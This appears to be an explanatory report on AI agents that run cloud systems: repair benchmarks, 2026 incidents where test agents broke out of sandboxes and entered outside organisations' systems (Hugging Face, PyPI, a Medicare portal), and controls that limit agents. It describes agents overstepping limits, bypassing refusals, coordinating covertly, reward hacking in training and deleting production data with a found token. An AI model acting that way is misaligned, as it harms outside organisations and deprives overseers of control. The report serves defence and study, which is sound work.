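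The filter made little difference to the agent's ordinary work. An agent using GPT-4.1 succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the filter and 18 without it. But those runs covered only two kinds of fault, a wrong network port and a missing database user, and neither depends on what visitors type. If the bakery's payment page crashed whenever a customer's name contained an apostrophe, the filter would hide the input that pointed to the cause.

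### How often agents repair the fault

Researchers evaluate operations agents by introducing a fault into a test copy of a service and checking whether the agent repairs it. Chen and colleagues used two such benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. *SREGym* (2026) is a newer one, named after site reliability engineering (SRE), the profession of keeping services running. All three usually give the agent one fault at a time, but *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced about 60 overlapping faults in an hour.

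| Benchmark | Date and models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | 2025, GPT-4o | STRATUS repaired 9 of 13 faults (69.2%) |
| ITBench | 2025, GPT-4o | STRATUS repaired 9 of 18 faults (50.0%) |
| SREGym | May 2026, "frontier agents" | Up to 72.6% of diagnoses and 78.5% of repairs succeeded |
| SRE-Marathon | September 2026, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna | Best score 41.3 out of 100; no method repaired more than 2.4% of faults in time |

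The SREGym figures are taken from Tian and colleagues, who quote them without naming the models. The ITBench result probably overstates how well STRATUS performs. In eight problems, restarting the affected components cleared the fault because the test software didn't reintroduce it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a restart may not fix a lasting fault, such as a wrong setting.

SRE-Marathon divides its points equally among linking alerts to the right fault, finding the cause and repairing it. The best agent earned nearly all its points on the first two tasks. It completed all three for only three faults, one when running on Kimi K2.5 and two on GPT-5.6 Luna. A system that used fixed rules and no language model scored 33.5, higher than all but one of the agents.

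The test conditions were deliberately harsh, with about six faults active at a time, each lasting only 4 to 12 minutes, and one agent turn every two minutes. In one case, Claude Code (running another company's model) found the broken service but made two useless setting changes before trying the right repair. By then the fault was due to end in two minutes, too late for the repair to work. A simple agent completed all three stages for none of its faults in the full test, but for 16.7% in shorter runs with five faults. The shorter runs differed in other ways too, so the lighter load may not explain the whole improvement. Tian and colleagues also kept each run under $8 and did not test OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.6 Sol, so the best available agents might do better.

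With Kimi K2.5, four of the nine agent methods increased disrupted customer traffic by 24% to 51% compared with leaving the faults alone. The same four methods reduced it with GPT-5.6 Luna. Each figure averages only three runs, one per application, so the size of the effect is uncertain. One agent also directed 35% of its actions at services unaffected by the fault it was supposed to repair.

### Repair with undo

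STRATUS limits the damage from a bad repair by treating the repair as a trial. It calculates the severity of the problem before and after as

severity = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

where A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service guarantees and L the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers that set how much each counts. The software records the state of the system, lets the agent run up to 20 commands and calculates the severity again. If severity has risen or the system has crashed, an undo program reverses the changes, starting with the latest. Otherwise the changes stay.

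Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two upgrades. The first raises severity from 15 to 22 while it is under way, then lowers it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the change. The second is faulty and raises severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS restores the original state. If STRATUS reversed a repair as soon as severity rose, it would also undo the good upgrade.

On AIOpsLab, GPT-4o repaired 2 of 13 faults when it had one attempt. It repaired 3 when it could retry without undoing its failed attempts, and 9 when it undid them first. The full system took an average of about 14 minutes per problem, compared with just over one minute for a single attempt. Undo made no difference to the success rate on ITBench, where restarts solved many of the problems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, finds that the evidence for practices such as rollback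 comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, with little from live services.

The guarantee that severity won't end up higher holds only if the undo is exact and nobody else changes the system in the meantime. It also doesn't cover the trial itself, so customers still experience the severity of 30 until the undo.

A harmful change can also pass the health check. For example, adding an attacker's package source may not trigger an alert or stop a machine. If the attacker then stops sending the faulty requests that caused the original alerts, those alerts clear and the malicious repair appears to have worked. Undoing changes that fail the health check therefore offers little protection against diagnoses planted by an attacker.

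Some actions can't be undone. STRATUS blocks the deletion of Kubernetes namespaces, which group an application's resources, and it moves files to a backup disk instead of deleting them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee a perfect undo for an application's own data or its interactions with outside systems. No rollback can recall an email, make a leaked password secret again or recover deleted data that has no backup. Restoring the bakery's database to an earlier state could also erase orders that arrived in the meantime.

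### A month of false repairs

Suppose the bakery's agent handles 200 alerts a month, all caused by real faults, and acts on every diagnosis. If 72.6% of its diagnoses are right, as in the best SREGym result, 27.4% are wrong. Suppose also that a quarter of the repairs based on wrong diagnoses make the service worse. Without undo, the expected number of harmful repairs is

200 × 0.274 × 0.25 = 13.7 a month.

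Undo helps only if the health check detects the harm and the action is reversible. If the check detects 80% of harmful repairs and the agent can reverse 90% of those, undo reverses 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of harmful repairs.

| Undo | Harmful repairs that remain each month |
|---|---|
| None | 13.7 |
| Succeeds in 72% of cases | 13.7 × 0.28 = 3.8 |
| Always succeeds | 0 |

Only the 27.4% comes from a test, and the other inputs are assumptions that a company would have to replace with its own figures. Even repairs that are successfully undone can cause disruption. If each of the 9.9 reversed repairs disrupts payments for five minutes before it is undone, the bakery's customers face about 49 extra minutes of payment problems a month.

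## Agents that entered systems outside their authorised scope

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents they were testing or training had broken into other organisations' systems, including an AI hosting platform, a security company and a government health portal. Nobody had asked the agents to break in, and no outsider had planted instructions for them to follow.

Most of these incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer measures how well a model can attack software before deciding what protections the model needs. Developers switch off some safeguards for these tests to see the model's full ability.

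### The July attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task requires an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a practice program and retrieve a string called a flag as proof. OpenAI gave each agent a sandbox without direct internet access and intended the agents to work separately. The agents could install software through an internal package service that was connected to the internet.

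The agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and reached the internet through it, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also used it to leave messages for one another. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

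Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce a correct flag without doing the task. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They hoped records of other runs on Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked. METR concludes that learning this was a stronger motive than stealing answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in could not have improved any agent's score.

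The agents used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, along with further flaws in the platform, to run commands on 41 production servers. OpenAI reports in its technical account that they also gained administrator-level control of a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from one server to several clusters in less than 13 hours. They used another company's customer application as a staging post, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its customers' data or its products.

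Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. The agents' written reasoning shows that many knew they were exceeding their task, but they joined because they thought the group's research would be useful and were inclined to help other agents. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face, then went ahead after another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this message as permission, much as a pipeline agent may treat a stranger's pull request as instructions. A few agents refused, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly infrastructure hacking".

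METR's investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. They examined events only up to 13 July. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so the only evidence on that comes from OpenAI.

### Warnings before the attack

The agents had started using the package service in this way two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent in training could not get a file it needed, so it left a note in the service asking other agents to supply it. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the service. At about that time, an internal team noticed some of the messages and the agents' forbidden internet access.

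On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run could continue. The agents' traffic crashed the service on 4 July. Security staff took it offline, removed the agents' access and repaired the flaws they had found. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

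Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Governance was therefore partly at fault, because people who saw the warning signs had no clear duty to report them to someone who could halt the tests. OpenAI has since set rules on who must respond and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

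OpenAI also had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after it knew what the agents had done.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

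OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. In six of them, Claude entered the systems of real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest in April.

In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's network and find a flag. According to the prompt, everything was a simulation and Claude had no internet access. Claude actually had access, because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. Claude therefore did not have to break out of anything, unlike OpenAI's agents. The prompt did not limit where Claude could search.

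| Model | Real systems reached | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | A company that shared its name with the fictional target, including several hundred rows of production data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | 15 systems that ran its malicious package, including a security company's scanner | Considered the possibility, then decided it was still in a simulation |
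| Internal research model, one run | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 had found setup instructions that told the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. To register an account, it tried to obtain money for a phone number. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. By then Mythos 5 had taken credentials from the security company's scanner, and it used them to get further into that company's systems.

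Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that the environment was staged, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, and never reconsidered.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. This is a fair description of the internal research model, which stopped when it understood where it was, and a partial defence of Mythos 5. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which assumed in two of the four runs that the real company must be part of the exercise, but didn't stop in any of the four after recognising that the system was real. Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond better, but cautions that it had not tested them under the same conditions.

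### The Medicare portal and other government sites

The agent that entered an Australian government portal on 18 June had been assigned research, not hacking. It was looking for information on public spending on medicine during OpenAI's evaluation of an unreleased model that lacked the usual safeguards. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

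The Medicare web portal refused some of the OpenAI agent's requests, but the agent found a way around the refusal. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, read parts of the site's program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the government called the impact relatively minor.

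An agent doing research on the internet needs to visit other people's websites. Its operator therefore can't rely on cutting off the network, and needs a rule that makes the agent stop when a site denies access. When the Medicare agent was denied access, it tried another approach, as coding agents often do after a blocked command, but it did so on another organisation's server.

Australian ministers initially said that OpenAI's agents had used three other government sites normally. In October, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government sites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

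OpenAI also disclosed incidents on US government sites. At the Department of Education, agents found keys meant for software developers and used them to gather data. Agents also collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that neither incident appeared to expose non-public information. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

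### How long the intrusions went unnoticed

| Case | First unauthorised entry | Developer identified it | Developer told the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Alert on 19 July; linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic's three incidents | April for the earliest | 24 July | 27 July, but one organisation had still not been reached by 30 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September |

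Hugging Face discovered its own breach and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI identified its agents as the likely cause. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened, through an email that OpenAI sent to a public inbox for security tips. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later and took the portal offline on 15 September, after confirming the weakness.

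OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the Medicare breach might never have become known without the email. He apologised for the delay and said the company would now notify affected organisations immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI is reviewing agent tests back to November 2025, which involves searching about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day.

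By late October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Developers found most known cases by searching old records, so developers that haven't searched may have similar cases they don't know about.

### OpenAI's pause and its outcome

In September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services, and some of the agents reached the live internet.

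The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The company blocked internet access for the resumed training. It also said that its exercise had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which is a weaker assurance than saying no route exists.

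On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published further weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

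### Faulty tests or overreaching models

Badly built tests could be the main cause of the intrusions. A developer who believes this would remove impossible tasks, check every network connection and tell the agent exactly which systems it may touch. Alternatively, the models may tend to overreach, pursuing tasks beyond what anyone authorised. In that case, better tests would hide the problem without fixing it, and customers could encounter it too.

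There is strong evidence that the tests contributed. Before the attack on Hugging Face, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

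Training may partly explain why the agent, given an impossible task, attacked another company instead of reporting failure. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common during training that contributed to the main model in the attack. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the interface had no setting for it. The agent took administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and received a reward. Repeated rewards of this kind can teach a model that exceeding its permissions works.

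Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). This fits the overreach explanation, which doesn't require the agent to want to cause harm. The Medicare case fits it too, because the agent wasn't in a hacking exercise and the website had refused it access. The PocketOS agent also went beyond its task in a customer's account, with no test environment involved.

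After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its scope while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the same model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial products. Because the model stayed the same, this difference can be attributed to its surroundings, which can therefore have a very large effect on how often an agent compromises systems outside its scope.

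A model's training probably matters too. OpenAI reports that the internal research model that drove most of the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part. The company had trained the internal model for persistence and for collaboration between agents. The comparison was not controlled, however, because the agents also influenced one another.

The two explanations are compatible. A missing file, an impossible task or an open connection gives an agent an opportunity to exceed its scope, and its training affects what it does next. Test design probably explains most of what happened with Anthropic's internal research model. The Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions are harder to explain without a tendency to overreach, because the agents bypassed barriers they encountered.

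A more decisive experiment would give the same model matched solvable and impossible tasks, with clear instructions about which systems were off limits. If the model still entered those systems during the solvable tasks, faulty tasks could not be the main cause. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to trace misconduct to the particular training runs that reinforced it. That could take weeks or months and would require extensive access to the developer's records.

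### What the results mean for ordinary use

The Hugging Face attack is weak evidence of how often an ordinary company agent, such as one that updates a website, would attack other organisations. It happened during evaluations in which OpenAI gave the agents hacking tasks, let some of them work far longer than its products allow and removed protections that customers normally have. The main model was also a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

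But GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part in the Hugging Face attack. One of its agents ran code on a production server, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. These agents ran with reduced safeguards, so their actions show what the model can do without the usual protections.

OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is encouraging, but the company calls the experiments preliminary and measured the effect on a single hacking test. If an agent overstepped in 5% of runs without protections, a hundredfold reduction would lower the rate to 0.05%, but a business that ran 10,000 such tasks a month would still expect five incidents. Ordinary tasks probably start from a much lower rate than hacking tests, though nobody can calculate that rate from these figures.

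The protections also depend on how a customer runs the model, because a business that connects it to its own software may not have the instructions and controls that OpenAI used in its comparison. One of those controls, auto-review, has a second model check commands that need elevated permissions before they run. OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run it tested, and recommends it to coding customers.

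## Limiting what an agent can do in cloud accounts

Auto-review depends on a second model, which can be wrong. A company can also set limits that apply regardless of what a model decides, by controlling which credentials an agent can read, which requests the cloud provider accepts and what survives a deletion.

In the PocketOS deletion, an agent used a stray Railway token to delete a production volume. The incident is a good test of these limits because it was short. The table goes through the deletion with one control added at a time, roughly in the order a request reaches them.

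| Control | Effect on the PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|
| Separate identity for the agent | None, because the agent used another identity's token |
| Narrower token | Stops it only if the token excludes deletion or production |
| Short-lived token | Stops it if the token had already expired |
| No stray secrets in the workspace | Stops it |
| Separate production account | Stops it only if the stray token belonged to another account |
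| Network limits | Stop it only if the agent could do its task without reaching Railway |
| Policy check on proposed plans | None, because the agent's request was never part of a plan |
| Delayed deletion | Saves the data but probably leaves a short outage |
| Backups out of the agent's reach | Reduce the loss |
| Logs that name the agent | None on the loss, but a faster investigation |

Of these controls, only removing the stray token would have prevented the deletion regardless of other conditions. A delay before deletion took effect would have made the deletion easy to reverse.

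### A separate identity for each agent

Agents often run under the account of whoever started them. The cloud provider then can't tell the two apart, and an administrator can't take a permission from the agent without taking it from the person too. OWASP (2025) lists identity and privilege abuse among the ten main risks for agents. PointGuard AI, a security vendor, argues in its summary of that entry, *OWASP ASI03*, that true least privilege is impossible for an agent without its own identity.

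With a separate identity, an administrator can grant the agent fewer rights than the engineer has and suspend it without locking the engineer out. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from NIST, also propose linking the agent's identity to the user it is working for. A service that knew both identities could allow only the actions that both may take:

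allowed = P(agent) ∩ P(user)

Here P is the set of actions an identity is allowed to take, and ∩ gives the actions common to both sets. This rule would prevent the confused deputy problem in the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario, where an employee asks a patching agent to clean up the firewall logs. The employee has no right to delete the logs, so the service would also refuse to let the agent delete them.

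The rule would not have helped PocketOS, because the agent could still have used the token it found, however few permissions its own identity had. Railway would have treated the request as coming from the token's owner.

Separate identities also create administrative work. If 50 engineers run four agents each, the company has 200 more identities, and someone must own each one and delete it when the work ends. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that companies including Okta and Cloudflare want agents to have unique credentials that an organisation can revoke at machine speed. Okta sells identity software, so it would benefit from such a requirement.

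Official guidance is unfinished. Booth and colleagues mostly ask questions, including how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal responses to their paper. NIST also plans security controls for single agents and groups of agents, but on 20 October 2026 its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed both only as proposed use cases. (US agencies must now call AI "super intelligence".) Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

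### Narrow and short-lived credentials

An administrator can restrict a credential by limiting where its holder can act or what they can do. Railway's token scopes limit only where the holder can act. Abdelwahab mentions granular permissions only for OAuth, a login method for outside applications.

PocketOS needed its token to manage web domains, presumably including those of its live service. A token limited to the production environment might still have let the agent delete the production volume. A safe token would have allowed only changes to domains.

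An expiry date would have been more useful. If the token had expired when the domain work ended, it would no longer have worked when the agent found it. Okta's *How to implement least privilege for AI agents* recommends tokens that expire when a task is complete, but adds that organisations still need a way to revoke active sessions. Expiry gives no protection while a token is valid, and the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds, far less than the lifetime of even a one-hour token.

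Both measures interrupt work. A long task fails halfway if its credential expires and nothing renews it, and an agent with narrow permissions will sometimes need one that nobody anticipated. After several denied requests, an administrator may be tempted to grant the agent a broad role to prevent more interruptions.

Agents can choose broader permissions than a task needs. Anthropic reports that someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A classifier blocked the change. One case doesn't establish how often this happens, but it is a good reason not to let an agent grant permissions, especially to itself.

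### Removing stray secrets

An engineer can start each agent in a fresh workspace that contains a copy of the project and the one credential the task needs. A separate store holds the company's other secrets and releases them only to the programs that use them. In such a workspace, the PocketOS agent would have found no Railway token to misuse and would have had to report the credential error or ask for help.

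Removing every credential from a workspace is hard. Scanning programs recognise many tokens by their format but can miss a password in someone's notes. The project's settings file may hold production passwords, as in the case NordLayer found. Many cloud servers can also obtain a credential from the provider through a local network address, so an agent on such a server may have access to a powerful credential even if the disk contains none. The initial cleanup takes the most work, including repairing old scripts that stop working when their tokens are removed.

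Railway offers a connection for AI tools that leaves no token on the disk. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may use. The agent receives a short-lived token and a fixed set of tools. It can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project. If it also has a command line, it can bypass those tools and use an old token, as the PocketOS agent did. Abdelwahab's claim that this connection makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue" is therefore too strong.

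### Separate accounts and network limits

A company can keep its production system in a separate cloud account, where credentials for the test account don't work. This protects well against mistakes. If an agent with only test credentials mistakes a live database for a test copy and tries to delete it, the deletion will fail.

Separating production from other environments doesn't protect it if one credential gives access to both. A Railway account token gives access to every workspace its owner belongs to, so moving production to another workspace would not have protected PocketOS. Even a separate account might not have helped, because a token for managing the live service's domains would probably have belonged to the production account.

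Railway also lets administrators restrict an environment. Other staff can still deploy new code to it, but they can't see its logs or its variables, which often contain passwords. This restriction would not apply to an agent running under an administrator's account. Separate environments also create more work for engineers, who must maintain two copies of the system and may find it harder to investigate faults that appear only in production.

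Network limits let an agent's machine connect only to approved addresses. They can stop the agent from sending data to an unknown site or contacting a provider it doesn't need. However, the PocketOS agent sent its deletion request to Railway's general API, and a staging task may well need the same address. If so, a firewall that let the agent restart a staging server would also have let the deletion through.

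A more elaborate filter could inspect each request and block deletions, but its owner would have to keep it up to date with every provider's commands. Anthropic describes isolated environments as safe but says they take a lot of work to maintain, because someone must configure each new capability, and anything that needs network access weakens the isolation.

### Planning with one identity and applying with another

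With infrastructure as code, an agent can propose a change without being able to make it. The agent edits the configuration files and holds a credential that can only read the cloud account. A pipeline then runs Terraform to produce a plan, and an ordinary program checks the plan against written rules. If the plan passes, a different identity applies it. Terraform can save a plan and later apply that exact plan, so the agent can't alter it after the check.

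A rule to protect stored data might look like this:

```
for each change in the plan:
    if the account is not a test account
    and the resource stores data
    and the change deletes or replaces the resource:
        refuse the whole plan
        notify the owner of the data
```

The rule covers replacement because Terraform makes some changes by deleting a resource and creating a new, empty one. It applies to every account except known test accounts, so it still covers a production account that someone forgot to label. The checking program should identify the account from the cloud provider's records, since an agent could change a label in the project's files. The program also needs its own list of resource types that store data, such as databases and volumes.

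This check would have blocked Grigorev's `destroy` command, because the plan would have listed the live database. Terraform has a simpler built-in setting, `prevent_destroy`, which rejects any plan to delete a marked resource. But the setting is in the same block of text that describes the resource, so an agent that removes the whole block also removes the protection.

The main weakness of a policy check is that an agent can bypass it. At PocketOS, the agent sent its request directly to Railway, so there was no plan to examine. The check works only if the identity that applies plans is the only one that can delete production data, so a single stray administrator's token is enough to defeat it. It also doesn't cover commands sent to the database itself, such as one that deletes every row in a table.

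The separation adds a few minutes to each change. Staff also need another way to remove unwanted databases and an emergency route for repairs. If the emergency route is too convenient, people will use it for ordinary work.

Project Navi, a small company, proposed a version of this separation to NIST for agents that write software. It puts the untrusted agent, a hardened intermediary and the runner with the powerful credentials in separate containers. Railway has a related feature that collects proposed changes, shows the user the differences and waits for the user to deploy them. Railway's own agent uses this feature for every destructive operation.

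Many companies want a deterministic policy layer, a check that always gives the same answer to the same request. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* lists it among the most frequent requests to NIST. Microsoft argues that the rules for agents are currently scattered among prompts, application code and separate policy programs, and has published a common format called the Agent Control Specification. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, a different project with the same abbreviation, defines points in an agent's software where policies can intervene. Such a policy can examine a shell command before it runs, but the command's text may not show what it will do. The cloud provider has better information, because it knows which volume belongs to the production database.

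### Deletion protection and delayed deletion

Many cloud databases have a deletion-protection switch. While it is on, the provider rejects every request to delete the database. This stops an agent that has picked the wrong target, but it may not stop one that works around obstacles to finish its task, because the credential that permits deletion often permits turning off the switch too. The PocketOS token covered everything in the account and might well have allowed an agent to turn the switch off. The switch gives much stronger protection if only a separate identity can turn it off. The drawback of the switch is an extra step whenever someone wants to delete a database.

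With delayed deletion, the provider accepts the request but keeps the data for a fixed period. A 48-hour delay would have been enough for PocketOS, because its customers were almost certain to notice that their bookings had disappeared. The same delay might not save an archive that a company opens once a month. The provider must also store the data for longer, which is a problem if the company is legally required to erase it quickly.

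People need this protection too. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted the wrong production volume with the same command. The customer was trying to resolve a conflict between two volumes, according to *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, a request on Railway's support forum. In a second thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window did not cover such deletions. Railway's staff therefore knew about the gap before the PocketOS deletion.

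The delay covers the deletion of a volume, but not the destruction of the data on it. An agent with a database password can still run DROP SCHEMA CASCADE, which deletes a group of tables and everything that depends on them. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked Railway for help after running this command. The volume was still there and working normally, and docrocket-mad was told that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had enabled backups or made some by hand.

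### Backups the agent cannot reach

Backups limit the loss when the other controls fail. If a company backs up its data every T hours and a deletion happens at a random time, it loses T/2 hours of data on average and T hours at most. With daily backups, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings, though it would have needed time to restore the rest.

These figures assume that the backups survive. The backups need to be in an account that no credential on the agent's machine can change, or in storage where the provider blocks deletion until a set date. PocketOS's ordinary backups had neither protection. Railway recovered the data from its off-site disaster copies, according to Particle.news' *PocketOS Data Restored After AI Agent Wipe*.

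A live replica, a second database that copies every change, cannot replace backups because it copies deletions too. Backups can also fail if an agent corrupts data and nobody notices until the last good copy has expired. The company pays for storage and for staff time to practise restoring data, which is the only way to find out whether the backups work.

### Logs that name the agent

If a log records the agent, the user and the task, staff can suspend the right identity and quickly find everything else the agent did. The log can't stop a nine-second deletion, and when an agent borrows a token, the provider's log may record only the token's owner.

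The agent must not be able to edit the logs of its actions, so they should be stored in a separate account. Booth and colleagues ask how to make such records tamper-proof and connect each action to the person who authorised it. Detailed logs are also a security risk because they may contain passwords that the agent read.

### What Railway and Amazon changed

Railway has extended its 48-hour delay to the programming interface and now also delays the deletion of a volume's backups. These changes protect customers without requiring them to do anything, which matters because PocketOS could have used a narrower token but didn't know that it should.

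Railway has done less about the token itself. Abdelwahab promised only to review how the website presents the choice of access. Administrators can also use a Railway feature called Guardrails to stop other staff from taking certain actions. When Abdelwahab wrote, it had two policies, both about exposing services to the public internet, so neither would have blocked a deletion.

Amazon doesn't say whether the peer review it introduced after the December interruption covers each change or only the engineer's access to production. If it covers only access, an agent could still delete an environment after a colleague has approved the engineer's access. The company mentions other safeguards but doesn't describe them.

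### Human approval and its limits

Human review adds protection only if the reviewer reads the request, and recent evidence suggests that people often don't read carefully. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in March. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. Anthropic also ran an experiment with prompts that people should have refused.

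A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in this result. The testers had no data of their own to lose, so an engineer working on a live database might be more careful. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more attentive. Low stakes also don't easily explain the decline during sessions, because the stakes stayed the same throughout. However, testers with longer sessions may have been less careful from the start.

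The number of requests makes careful review difficult even for a conscientious person. Suppose k agents each make r requests an hour and a reviewer needs t seconds to examine one. The share that the reviewer can examine is

3,600 / (t × k × r), up to a maximum of 1.

If each agent makes a request every 20 seconds, r is 180. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who keeps three or four sessions open at once, so the table compares one agent with four.

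| Time spent on each request | Share examined, one agent | Share examined, four agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100% | 50% |
| 1 minute | 33% | 8% |
| 5 minutes | 7% | 2% |

This example assumes a request rate and a reviewer who does no other work. If each review takes a minute and the agents wait for every answer, four agents will work at a twelfth of their normal speed. This puts the reviewer under constant pressure to click faster.

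A company can reduce the pressure by sending people fewer, more important decisions. If automatic rules handle the routine requests and leave only the three of 720 each hour that would change production, a reviewer can spend five minutes on each and use only a quarter of the hour. People also seem to pay more attention to whole plans than to individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans must be matters of taste rather than danger, but a person who rejects a plan has probably read at least part of it.

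The reviewer also needs to see what the action will affect. The PocketOS request identified the volume only by a long string of letters and digits and didn't include the word "production". An attentive engineer could have approved it, thinking it was part of the staging work. A useful approval screen would show the name of the database, the account it belongs to and how much data will be deleted.

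### Written instructions, training and classifiers

PocketOS reportedly had written rules too. Particle.news's *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent admitted breaking explicit rules against destructive actions. The admission is poor evidence of why the agent acted, but if the rules existed, they didn't stop the agent from making the request.

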